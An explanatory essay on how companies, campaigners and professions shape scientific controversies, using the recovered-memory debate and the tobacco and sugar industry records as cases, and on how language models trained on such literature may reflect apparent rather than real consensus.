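# How AI systems should present scientific controversies shaped by interested parties

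## What does it mean for interested parties to shape a scientific controversy?

A scientific controversy is a disagreement among researchers about what the evidence shows. Most concern few people outside the field. But when a court verdict, a product's sales or a profession's standing depends on the outcome, companies, campaigners, professional bodies and litigants begin to pay for studies, brief journalists and publish their own accounts. The written record then mixes research with advocacy, and later readers often cannot tell them apart. Well-known cases involve tobacco and sugar companies. Another case is recovered memory. Adults report memories of childhood abuse that they could not recall for years, and psychologists have long disagreed about how such memories arise.

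Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from this same record. People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a doctor or an encyclopedia, so it matters how a chatbot answers when interested parties helped write the texts its answer draws on.

### One question and several counts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can people repress memories of abuse?" *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* sets out the strict sense of repression, in which the mind stores a memory intact but keeps it out of reach because it is too painful. The person asking may mean something looser. Either way, one simple method is to gather the texts on each side and give the answer that more of them support.

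The balance of yes and no answers depends on where one looks. Anderson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Repressed memories and the body keeps the score*, surveyed 1,581 US adults, and 94% agreed that people can repress traumatic memories for many years and then recover them. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* reports that 90% of practitioners of EMDR, a trauma therapy that uses guided eye movements, endorsed dissociative amnesia. Psychiatric manuals use this diagnosis for an inability to recall important personal information, usually after trauma. *Recovered Memories of Childhood Trauma*, a public leaflet from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), also answers yes, "under certain circumstances". A simple tally would count it with the other yeses, but its question is whether people can forget childhood trauma, which they might do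 by ordinary forgetting, with no special mechanism.

Research papers look like a better place to count. *A scientometric and descriptive review on the debate about repressed memories* (Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) classified 434 publications from 1969 to 2022 by the position their authors took. It also reported an earlier, much smaller count by the psychologist Olivier Dodier, a co-author of the review.

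| Publications | In favour of repressed memory | Neutral | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 434 | 40.8% | 29.5% | 29.7% |
| Clinical psychology journals (177) | 53.7% | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| Experimental psychology journals (68) | 16.2% | 26.5% | 57.4% |
| Dodier's count (16) | 31% | 13% | 56% |

So the majority reverses between one kind of journal and another, and between the large count and the small one. It also depends on the year, since 46% of the favourable papers came out between 1994 and 2000. *Suppressing Memory* describes how the media also changed, quickly moving from a belief in recovered memories to a story about false accusations after some highly publicised court cases.

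The 434 papers also do not represent 434 separate judgements, because twenty authors wrote 48.1% of them. One of the twenty, Henry Otgaar, is also an author of the count, and both he and Mangiulli have argued for scepticism elsewhere. This does not undermine the result, because two of the three people who coded the papers came from outside the team, the coders agreed closely, and the overall figure went against the sceptics.

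Even the choice of what to search for can help support an argument. For *Current scientific interest in dissociative amnesia* (2023), Pope, Schnabel and Hudson searched a medical database for that diagnosis and found only 89 publications for 2011–2020. Battista and colleagues report that Pope's team took this result as a sign that researchers do not widely accept the concept.

More careful counting would not help much, because the texts do not all address the same question. Of the papers in favour of repressed memory, 35% specified an unconscious block and 18% a conscious one; many left the point open. A count also ignores the quality of each paper's evidence and people's various reasons for writing.

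### The terms

An *interested party* is a person or organization whose finances, public standing, legal position or cause can be helped or harmed by what the public thinks science says. In a lawsuit over a recovered memory, the daughter who sues and the father she accuses are both interested parties. Having an interest does not make someone wrong, and one of these two is presumably telling the court something close to the truth.

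*Consensus* means wide agreement among qualified researchers, based on evidence from several independent lines of work. For example, population studies, animal experiments and the chemistry of smoke led researchers to agree that smoking causes lung cancer. *Apparent consensus* is the agreement that appears in the available texts. It may come from selection, publicity or repetition, as when a hundred web pages copy one press release and look like a hundred opinions.

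To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know a claim's *provenance*, meaning who produced it, who paid for it, and which texts it passed through. A diet tip in a newspaper, for example, might come from a press release about a trial that the food's manufacturer paid for. Provenance also shows how much *independent evidence* there is. Reports are independent if they don't share data, authors or sponsors, so each adds weight. A team that publishes twice on the same group of abuse victims does not supply independent evidence in the way that two teams interviewing different groups on separate grants do.

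An answer can create *false balance* by presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence is not equal, as a broadcaster does by giving a climate scientist and a climate-change denier five minutes each with no further comment. It can also create *false certainty* by presenting a live dispute as settled, as a chatbot would if it told the person above that psychologists no longer disagree about repression. In an article on memory reporting from Columbia University, the journalism professor James W. Carey described the habit that produces false balance, in which breaking news tends to consist of "the charges and the countercharges". He said reporters ought to go back later and say what the research shows.

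### Whose interests

The most obvious interest is financial. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* reports that in the next month two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. One chair's topic was the drug's medicinal potential.

Other interests are legal. Several US states have lengthened the time adults have to sue over childhood abuse, and Anderson and colleagues note that New York now gives them until age 55. The longer the gap between event and lawsuit, the more a case may depend on whether a court accepts delayed memories, and both sides then need definite scientific findings. Professional interests are less visible. A therapist who has spent a career helping patients recover memories has a lot to lose if the memories are false, and a researcher who built a reputation on false memory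 has something to lose if they are true. Moral interests may be the strongest. Some people fear for abuse victims whom nobody believes and others for parents imprisoned for abuse that never happened, and both fears have a basis.

Even if everyone has an interest, it doesn't follow that those interests cancel out or that money matters least. A Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, came close to the second view in 2005, when he ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the research.

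In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that a conflict of interest differs from an ordinary interest in three ways. First, a person can in principle get rid of a conflict of interest, for instance by selling shares, but nobody can get rid of a training in psychology. Second, its bias runs in a predictable direction. A sponsor wants results that favour the product, while a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Third, its influence can extend well past one individual, because sponsorship amplifies one set of views. They add that excluding people for their convictions has drawbacks, citing an analysis of advisory committees at the US drug regulator in which every withdrawal over an "intellectual" conflict preceded a decision that suited industry.

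The argument is persuasive about money, but it fits recovered memory less well, because a professional society or a campaign can also push steadily in one direction and reach a large audience, with or without a company's backing. I therefore use "interested party" as the wider term, which includes people whom Bero and Grundy would not describe as having a conflict of interest. Although every side has interests, those interests may not have distorted the record equally.

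### Four places where influence enters

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), the fullest account of corporate influence on science, reviewed 68 works on eight industries, from tobacco and gambling to pharmaceuticals, and sorted the companies' methods into 19 strategies. A reader judging a body of research can group most of these strategies under four things that an interested party can change.

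Interested parties can change which studies exist. Companies fund what Legg and colleagues call "safe" research, which draws attention away from a product's harms. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of food-industry research projects in which 40% dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every one of those exercise studies were honest and correct, a reader of the whole set would come away thinking that obesity is mostly about exercise. Similarly, most industry-funded drug trials in a 2006 overview compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of itself, so they could not show whether a competitor's drug worked better. Some gaps in research have other causes. For example, psychologists have never tried to implant a memory of severe abuse in a volunteer, because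 research ethics forbid it.

An interested party can also change what the studies report. It may control the design and analysis, play down an unfavorable result within a paper, or keep the paper from being published. This usually shows up as the *funding effect*, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes the effect as well established across sectors and independent of a study's methodological quality. Readers therefore can't rely on the methods section to reveal the problem, because a trial can follow every rule and still ask a question that suits the sponsor, or a similar trial with less favorable results may have gone unpublished.

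Interested parties also shape controversies through publicity. Legg and colleagues found companies setting up front groups, training journalists and funding many separate voices to manufacture the appearance of scientific consensus. They also found companies demanding press coverage for their arguments in the name of "balance". *Turning the tables on industry narratives* reports that companies repeat the same core messages at every level and on every platform, while charities, universities and public agencies answer piecemeal. But claims can also gain wide publicity without a corporate plan. *The Body Keeps the Score*, a popular book on trauma by Bessel van der Kolk, had spent 331 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list by February 2025, and a television actor's TikTok recommendation of it drew 1.2 million views. In a survey by Anderson and colleagues, who think the book's claims lack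 empirical support, 77% of respondents agreed with one of those claims, that repressed memories can create problems in the body.

Finally, an interested party can change the words the public uses to think about a controversy. Industries have promoted the labels "junk science" and "sound science", which let a speaker dismiss a study without discussing it, and they have described the harms of their products as a matter of individual responsibility. Words can also mislead when nobody intends them to. When Anderson and colleagues asked about half of their respondents whether they had ever recovered a memory of childhood abuse that they had not previously remembered, 113 said yes. Follow-up questions showed that 61 of the 113 had never lost the memory, so a newspaper that printed only the first figure would roughly double the number of recovered memories. Some of the 61 had always known that they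 were abused, and others had always remembered the events but only later came to regard them as abuse.

### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The companies that make the most widely used chatbots disclose little about these collections, but some open projects publish theirs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% came from web pages and 13.6% from academic documents. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources for the model's predecessor, OLMo 2, as web pages, academic papers, mathematics, computer code, Wikipedia and the free textbooks of Wikibooks. Other developers have added large numbers of published books.

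Web text thus outweighs scholarship in Olmo 3 by more than five to one. Developers filter web text before using it. For OLMo 2, they scored an already cleaned web collection with an automatic quality classifier and kept only the top tenth. Such a classifier scores a page by its wording, so a well-written industry factsheet can pass as easily as a well-written review.

A second round of training teaches the model which answers to prefer. People, or another model following written principles, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The choice of comparisons makes some difference to what the model says. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a small model scored 42.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, before training on five different preference collections.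 Its scores afterwards ranged from 41.6 to 44.4, which are modest changes, and one of the five collections lowered the score.

Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, in which software searches for documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Retrieval can supply a study that appeared after training ended, but it can also reduce the literature the model draws on to the few pages a search engine ranked highest. The answer to the question about repressed memory would depend heavily on whether the ISTSS leaflet or an experimental psychologist's review ranked first.

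Models are usually trained on text that is not labelled with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes putting each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, which helps a model to distinguish a meme about a chief executive from a financial report. However, in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels were worse than unlabelled models at inferring a text's hidden characteristics from a short prompt, and only about as good with a long one. The first study's tests with scrambled addresses also showed that the labels served mainly to group documents by source. An address does not reveal who paid for a page. A ghostwritten article, one that an undisclosed party substantially wrote and outside academics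 signed, has the same address as any other article in its journal.

A language model learns what its training texts assert, but seldom why they were written. A paper may disclose who sponsored a trial, but the news stories, factsheets and forum posts that repeat its finding usually leave the sponsor out. Studies that a company shelved are missing from the training data. Court archives and historians' books sometimes reveal this history years later, and a model may well train on those too, but nothing connects them to the thousands of pages that still repeat the original claims.

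## What did the tobacco and sugar companies do, and what is disputed about it?

Much of what outsiders know about how companies shape science comes from cigarette makers' files. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced those companies to hand over millions of internal documents, and some of the researchers who studied them later looked for similar documents from the sugar industry. Historians broadly agree about tobacco, and a federal court examined the evidence at length. They disagree about what the sugar industry did, and even more about what effect it had.

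### The tobacco campaign

Researchers published the first solid evidence of smoking's dangers in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. Late in 1953, another team reported that mice grew tumours when cigarette tar was painted on their backs. Within weeks, Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, brought together the heads of every major cigarette maker except Liggett & Myers at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December, and PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to 15 December.

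The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised the tobacco companies. In a memo of 24 December, which PBS reproduces, the firm wrote of "a serious problem of public relations". The companies had evidence that their product killed people, and they hired the firm before they appointed a scientist.

At least one tobacco company had reason to think the evidence against smoking was good. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company. He concluded, in a report that stayed in the company's files, that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

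On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities did not agree on which was responsible, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, the list of charges in the later federal case, begins with this advertisement and summarises the companies' promises to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and tell the public what the research found. Those promises matter because a company that promises to share what it learns and then withholds bad news is harder to defend than one that honestly doubts a finding.

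The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, was meant to fund the science. Its scientific side looked respectable because a board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications and the scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist and former university president. Little believed, independently of the industry, that heredity explained a great deal of cancer. In its proposed findings for the trial, the Department of Justice (2003) treated the choice of these scientists as part of the scheme, along with the committee's public relations.

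Two industry insiders described the research that the grants funded. In a 1958 document quoted on Tobacco Tactics, a website run by University of Bath researchers, Liggett & Myers observed that the committee's work did not relate directly to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett had stayed out of the committee, so it may have been inclined to criticize it. But Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, gave much the same account in 1963, calling most of the research "diffuse" and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

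Meanwhile the tobacco industry publicised material suggesting that something other than smoking caused disease. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels, a public health professor, described a newsletter that the industry mailed to doctors and researchers, with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

The same account quotes the most famous sentence in the tobacco files, which begins "Doubt is our product". It comes from a 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The memo is genuine and is available in an online archive at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), but because it is so famous, it is often taken to prove more than it does. It was one company's proposal about publicity,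 written fifteen years after the Plaza meeting, and Michaels presents it as revealing the strategy that Hill & Knowlton devised. The slogan alone would not support that account of the strategy, but the papers from 1953 and the committee's record do.

### How honest research can distract

Many of the scientists who took tobacco money did competent work and reported it truthfully, but the money still did harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a sponsor can mislead the public without anyone committing fraud. In "industrial selection", a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. In "industrial distraction", a company promotes research on other causes of the harm linked to its product, as the food industry did with exercise studies. The paper's tobacco example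 is research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so a reader who dismissed those studies because of who promoted them would end up with a false belief.

A sponsor can draw attention away from one cause of a disease by funding sound research on others. Suppose a field has published 100 sound studies on the causes of lung cancer, 40 of them about smoking. A sponsor then pays for 100 equally sound studies on asbestos, viruses and heredity. Smoking's share of the literature falls from 40% to 20% without anyone publishing a false claim. A spokesman can then truthfully say that scientists are studying many causes.

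Tobacco companies later funded a Center for Indoor Air Research, which kept two kinds of research apart. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described it in a talk that the National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023) summarises. The peer-reviewed projects gave the center its scientific standing and dealt with matters such as fumes from carpets, or whether an office plant improves the air. The projects without peer review dealt with secondhand smoke, and the companies used them in court.

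### How the files came out, and what the court found

The companies did not disclose any of this voluntarily. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF. The first published research on internal tobacco documents appeared the following year, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Lawsuits then made far more documents public, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* describes, and UCSF put the papers online. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* puts the settlement at $206 billion over 25 years.

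The federal government sued the tobacco companies separately, in a case the Department of Justice summarizes in *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. It filed the suit on 22 September 1999 under a law against racketeering, and the trial opened five years later before Judge Gladys Kessler, without a jury. Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006, in an opinion that the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* puts at 1,682 pages. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

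Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about the harms of smoking, its addictiveness, the supposed benefits of low-tar cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and secondhand smoke. Tobacco Tactics quotes her as calling the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". She ordered the companies to publish corrections, which ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals.

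Philip Morris and its parent company told reporters that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. That headline could mislead, since this was a civil case and nobody was convicted of a crime. But a civil trial is still a demanding test of the allegations, because the companies had strong reasons to find an innocent explanation for the documents and enough money to look for one.

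The companies' private and public statements differed especially widely on addiction. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Through the 1980s, the companies kept denying that nicotine was addictive. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, explained why in an internal memo: the companies could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. As late as October 1997, Philip Morris would tell the US Senate only that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

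The surviving tobacco files also have gaps, even though tobacco is the best-documented case of corporate influence on science. According to the Department of Justice, Kessler found in 2004 that eleven Philip Morris executives had violated her order to preserve documents, and she fined the company $2.75 million.

### The 1967 sugar review

Glantz, who had received the leaked tobacco papers, later joined Cristin Kearns, a dentist who had begun searching libraries for the sugar industry's correspondence. With Laura Schmidt, they published *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016. The letters they used were in university archives, among the papers of scientists who had advised or worked for the industry, and no court had forced their release. The correspondence with the key scientist, Mark Hegsted of Harvard, came to 27 documents totaling 31 pages.

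Their account begins with John Hickson, research director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. By the early 1960s a few scientists, notably John Yudkin in London, were arguing that sugar contributed to heart disease. In 1964 Hickson proposed looking for weak points in their experiments, repeating the studies with corrections and publishing the results. The aim, set before any of this research was done, was for the trade to "refute our detractors".

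In 1965 the foundation commissioned Hegsted and his Harvard colleague Robert McGandy to review the evidence under their department head, Fredrick Stare. It eventually paid $6,500, about $48,900 in 2016 money. Hickson sent the authors articles and made clear that he cared most about the claims against sugar. Hegsted replied that they knew of his interest and "will cover this as well as we can". In 1966 Hegsted explained a delay by saying that whenever a group in Iowa published new findings, the authors had to "rework a section in rebuttal". Hickson saw drafts, and late that year he told Hegsted that the result was "quite what we had in mind".

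The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967, without mentioning the foundation. The review played down the evidence against sugar. MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists to point blame* (2016) reports that the review concluded there was "no doubt" that cutting fat was the best change in diet to prevent heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz complained that it supported this conclusion with few details of the studies and no quantitative results.

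The remark about rebuttal is the most awkward part of the letters for the Harvard group, because it suggests that they set out to answer unwelcome evidence rather than weigh it. But scientists who are sure that a rival laboratory is wrong also talk this way when nobody is paying them. The undisclosed sponsorship is easier to judge, because readers in 1967 had no way of knowing that a party to the dispute had commissioned the review, suggested some of the reading for it and approved of the draft.

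The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, conceded in 2016 that the foundation should have been more open about its research, but added that journals did not expect authors to disclose industry funding when the research was published.

The sugar industry dealt with these scientists for decades. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces sugar money to Stare from 1944, and also to Ancel Keys, the physiologist who did most to promote the theory that fat causes heart disease. The early dates show a long relationship that readers did not know about. But Stare's first project was about tooth decay, and the dispute over fat and sugar took shape only in the 1950s, so the earliest money can't have bought a position in it. In the 1970s Stare also advised the largest US sugar manufacturer on how to answer attacks on its product, according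 to *In defense of sugar*, which describes the industry's publicity campaign in those years.

### Project 259

*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017), published a year after the paper on the review, describes a study that the foundation paid for and then dropped. In some experiments, table sugar had raised certain fats in the blood more than starch did, possibly because gut bacteria handled the two differently. To test this explanation, the foundation gave W.F.R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 (about $188,000 in 2016 money) between June 1968 and September 1970.

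Pover used rats that had no gut bacteria because they had grown up in sterile isolators. In August 1970 he reported that these rats' triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell sharply on a high-sugar diet. If sugar raised triglycerides in ordinary rats but not in germ-free ones, bacteria were probably responsible. For the decisive test, Pover planned to give the same rats bacteria, keep them on sugar and see whether their triglycerides rose. He thought this would take about 18 weeks.

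The foundation did not pay for that step. In September 1970 Hickson told sugar executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation knew that Pover had no other funder lined up. Kearns and colleagues found no sign that it doubted the quality of the work, and they found no published results.

An earlier observation from the project may have alarmed the sugar trade more. The urine of rats fed sugar contained less of a substance that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on a basic diet. Other researchers had linked high levels of that enzyme to bladder cancer. US law at the time threatened the approved status of any food that caused cancer in animals, and in October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration acted against cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, because of bladder tumours in rats.

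The evidence from Project 259 is weaker than this suggests. The comparison diet was a pellet of cereal, soybean and whitefish meal with yeast and vitamins, so any difference between it and the sugar diet could have come from any of the ingredients. Pover wrote in August 1970 that he had "yet to feed the starch diet". The enzyme finding was a preliminary observation, and the foundation's report contains no data from it. Equipment delays had already held the project up and the foundation was reorganising, so it might have ended the funding for reasons unrelated to the findings. Kearns and colleagues say they do not know why the results were never published.

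The researchers' university, UCSF, described the work more boldly. Its *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017) quotes Kearns as saying that the trade "proved to itself" in 1969 that calories from sugar and starch have different metabolic effects. In its own report, the foundation called the enzyme result one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats on the two diets. But one early observation in rats proves very little about people. The documents do support the claim that a funder with a stake in the answer stopped a study about three months before it could produce a result that might have hurt the funder.

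### The historians' reply

Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) challenged the whole account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, published in *Science* that February. They said they were not defending the sugar industry, but argued that Kearns's group had stretched the comparison with tobacco too far and judged scientists of the 1960s by later standards.

Their case depends heavily on the order of events. Hegsted's team had just finished a large feeding study, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol while sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for the study and disliked the result. The sugar trade learned of the findings afterwards and then offered money for a review. On this account, the trade found a scientist who already agreed with it, rather than changing his mind, and who had recently shown that he would publish results his sponsors did not want.

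They also argued that food companies commonly paid for research. According to the summary in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), food companies funded supporters of both theories, and journals did not require authors to disclose it. The case against fat also had support independent of the 1967 review, including the Framingham Heart Study, which followed the residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. The American Heart Association had already advised all Americans to limit saturated fat.

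Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (May 2018). They said that Johns and Oppenheimer had criticised news stories, press releases and a podcast rather than the papers themselves. They considered Hegsted's willingness to annoy the dairy industry irrelevant, because the review had judged the studies against sugar more harshly than the studies against fat. They said scientists in the 1960s already knew that they should apply the same criteria to both. They also denied having concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy", saying they had concluded only that it fitted with other evidence of a long history of industry influence.

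Johns and Oppenheimer replied on the same page that authors are responsible for their words wherever they appear, and quoted interviews in which the UCSF group credited the review with derailing the discussion of sugar for decades. They have a point, since Kearns called the review "very influential" in a radio interview on WHQR (2016) and said that it "served to shift us off of that path". UCSF's *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016) made a similar claim in its headline. The 2016 paper was more careful, though less so than the letter implies. Its authors suggested in the abstract that the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose".

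The two sides of this argument are often answering different questions. One is whether the Harvard scientists behaved badly by the standards of their time. The historians have strong evidence that not disclosing funding was common then, although it still misled readers in 1967.

Another disputed question is whether the money changed the text. Johns and Oppenheimer correctly note that nobody has shown that the review would have come out differently without the money, though this would be very hard to show. But that does not clear the sponsor, because what they describe is very close to industrial selection. If a trade body pays a sincere scientist to write up views that suit it, the literature gains a prominent review that might not otherwise exist. The scientist's sincerity counts in his favour but does not make the literature more balanced.

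The UCSF group's evidence is weakest on whether the review changed dietary advice. The advice against saturated fat came before the review, and large studies supported it independently. To show that the review mattered, someone would have to trace its use by the committees that wrote later guidelines, and no one can do that from letters between a sponsor and its authors.

### Sugar, fat and heart disease now

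Later research has not fully supported either side of the 1960s argument. The case against saturated fat has held up reasonably well. Saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, and a 2020 Cochrane Collaboration review of randomised trials found that people who cut down on it for at least two years had about 17% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, though it found little or no effect on deaths. The benefit also seems to depend on what people eat instead, and vegetable oils rich in polyunsaturated fat are better replacements than refined starch or sugar.

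Sugar appears to be more harmful than the 1967 review suggested. It can raise triglycerides, and sugary drinks contribute to weight gain and diabetes, which raise the risk of heart disease. Researchers still dispute whether sugar does particular harm beyond its calories. In 2017, Kearns and colleagues described that debate as open and noted that studies with food-industry ties tended to favor one side.

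So Yudkin was right that sugar deserved attention, and Keys and Hegsted were right about saturated fat. Bonnie Liebman, nutrition director of a consumer group that campaigns for healthier food, made this point in *Both saturated fat and sugar promote heart disease, despite industry lobbying* when the sugar papers first came out. She warned the public not to treat the findings as a reason to abandon the advice on saturated fat.

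The warning was needed because other companies gain when people blame sugar. Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) pointed out that the National Dairy Council had supported a widely cited analysis clearing saturated fat of a role in heart disease, and that a paper finding no benefit in replacing fat with sugar had authors with ties to the dairy and beef industries. A reader who distrusts the fat theory because of sugar money and turns to its critics may end up relying on research with dairy or beef industry ties instead.

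### How far the two cases are alike

The tobacco and sugar industries both set up research bodies, chose sympathetic scientists and kept quiet about findings that could hurt them. They also shared staff. In *That Time Big Tobacco Hired a Sugar Researcher*, Mustain concludes from one such hire that the sugar industry first developed the methods that tobacco made famous. The dates are consistent with this, since the sugar foundation's research programme began in 1943, ten years before the Plaza meeting. But a shared employee shows only that the methods could have passed from one industry to the other, not that they did the same damage in both.

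The most important difference between the tobacco and sugar cases is the strength of the evidence at the time. By the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, population studies, animal experiments and autopsies all indicated that smoking was harmful, but the companies kept telling the public that nobody knew. Teague's survey and Yeaman's memo show that some of the companies' own people had concluded that it was. The evidence on sugar and heart disease was unsettled in 1967. Johns and Oppenheimer say that the sugar theory "had barely gotten off the ground", and even Kearns told her radio interviewer that there "really were two sides of the story". The sugar papers also contain no clear evidence that the industry privately knew of harm, and the closest they come is a remark about the urine of rats.

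The historical record is also stronger for tobacco than for sugar. Opposing lawyers argued over the tobacco documents for years before a judge ruled on them. The sugar story depends on a much smaller set of letters that one research group found and interpreted, and the main challenge to that interpretation came from two historians writing in a journal. The sugar story may still be true, but someone could accept every letter as genuine and reasonably reject the claim that the sugar trade misdirected American diets for decades.

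That larger claim has nevertheless entered the scientific literature. *John Yudkin's hypothesis*, a 2024 review, states that the foundation's efforts contributed to the dismissal of Yudkin's work and shaped the American Heart Association's dietary recommendations, such as its advice to eat less saturated fat. Yet the association had issued that advice before the 1967 review appeared. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health*, from 2023, is more careful and mentions that some researchers contest the claims. A chatbot that has learned the tobacco story might easily tell the sugar story the same way, since so many texts already do, while the exchange in which Kearns's group disowned the strongest version takes up only two pages of a journal's letters section.

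## What does the evidence on recovered memory show?

Much of the evidence about tobacco and sugar came from papers that companies had kept private. Psychologists who disagree about recovered memory have published most of theirs, and one team recently put its raw data online, where critics reanalysed it. Calling a memory *recovered* means only that the person reports having gone a long time without recalling it, and leaves open whether the event happened. People who argue about such memories are usually arguing about one or more of these claims:

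1. People can go for years without recalling real abuse and later recall it.
2. A special mechanism, repression, causes this forgetting.
3. Suggestion can give people false memories of whole events.
4. Suggestive therapy has produced false memories of abuse.
5. "False memory syndrome" is a recognised condition.

All five claims could be true at once, and the evidence for them varies widely. But people tend to accept the first two together or the last three together, as if they were choosing a side.

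### Forgetting real abuse and recalling it later

Researchers can study whether people forget abuse by interviewing adults whose abuse was recorded when they were children. Linda Meyer Williams did this for *Recall of Childhood Trauma* (1994). She traced 129 women who had been examined at a city hospital in the 1970s, at ages from ten months to twelve years, after reports of sexual abuse. About 17 years later, interviewers asked them detailed questions about their lives, including any sexual abuse, without mentioning the hospital record. Of the 129 women, 38% did not report the abuse in the record.

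Some of these women may have remembered the recorded abuse and kept quiet, but about two-thirds of them told the interviewer about other sexual abuse, so reluctance probably doesn't explain most of the silence. Others had been too young to remember, since adults recall almost nothing from their first two or three years. But roughly a quarter of those who had been 11 or 12 also failed to mention the recorded abuse, so age doesn't explain every case. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for research on false memories, replied with two colleagues that people forget all sorts of things and that the 38% was not evidence of repression.

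That reply is fair. Williams's result is also limited because the women who did not report the abuse had not recovered a memory of it, so their cases can't show that recovery happens. In a second paper, in 1995, Williams reported that about one in six of the women who did recall the abuse said they had once forgotten it. This is more direct evidence of recovery, although it relies on the women's memory of their own forgetting.

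Forgetting may also be less common than Williams found. *False memories in forensic psychology*, a review, describes a follow-up about 13 years after the abuse in which more than 85% of respondents reported it, so most victims remember on either study's figure. Some of those who did not report it had been as young as two when they were abused, and some did not want to talk about it.

In *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for corroboration of adults' reported memories of childhood sexual abuse, such as another person who had learned of the abuse within a week, another victim of the same abuser, or a confession. They found it for 45% of the 71 people who had always remembered the abuse, 37% of the 41 who had recalled it outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recalled it in therapy. People who recalled the abuse outside therapy also reported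 being much more surprised by the memory, which suggests that those in therapy had come to expect one.

This is good evidence that some recovered memories concern real events, but weaker evidence that memories recovered in therapy are false. More than half of the people who had always remembered also lacked corroboration, and few would call their memories false for that reason. The therapy group also had only sixteen people. Even if one in six memories recovered in therapy could be corroborated, a sample of that size would contain no corroborated case about 5% of the time. And the people who recovered memories in therapy may have differed from the others in ways that made witnesses harder to find.

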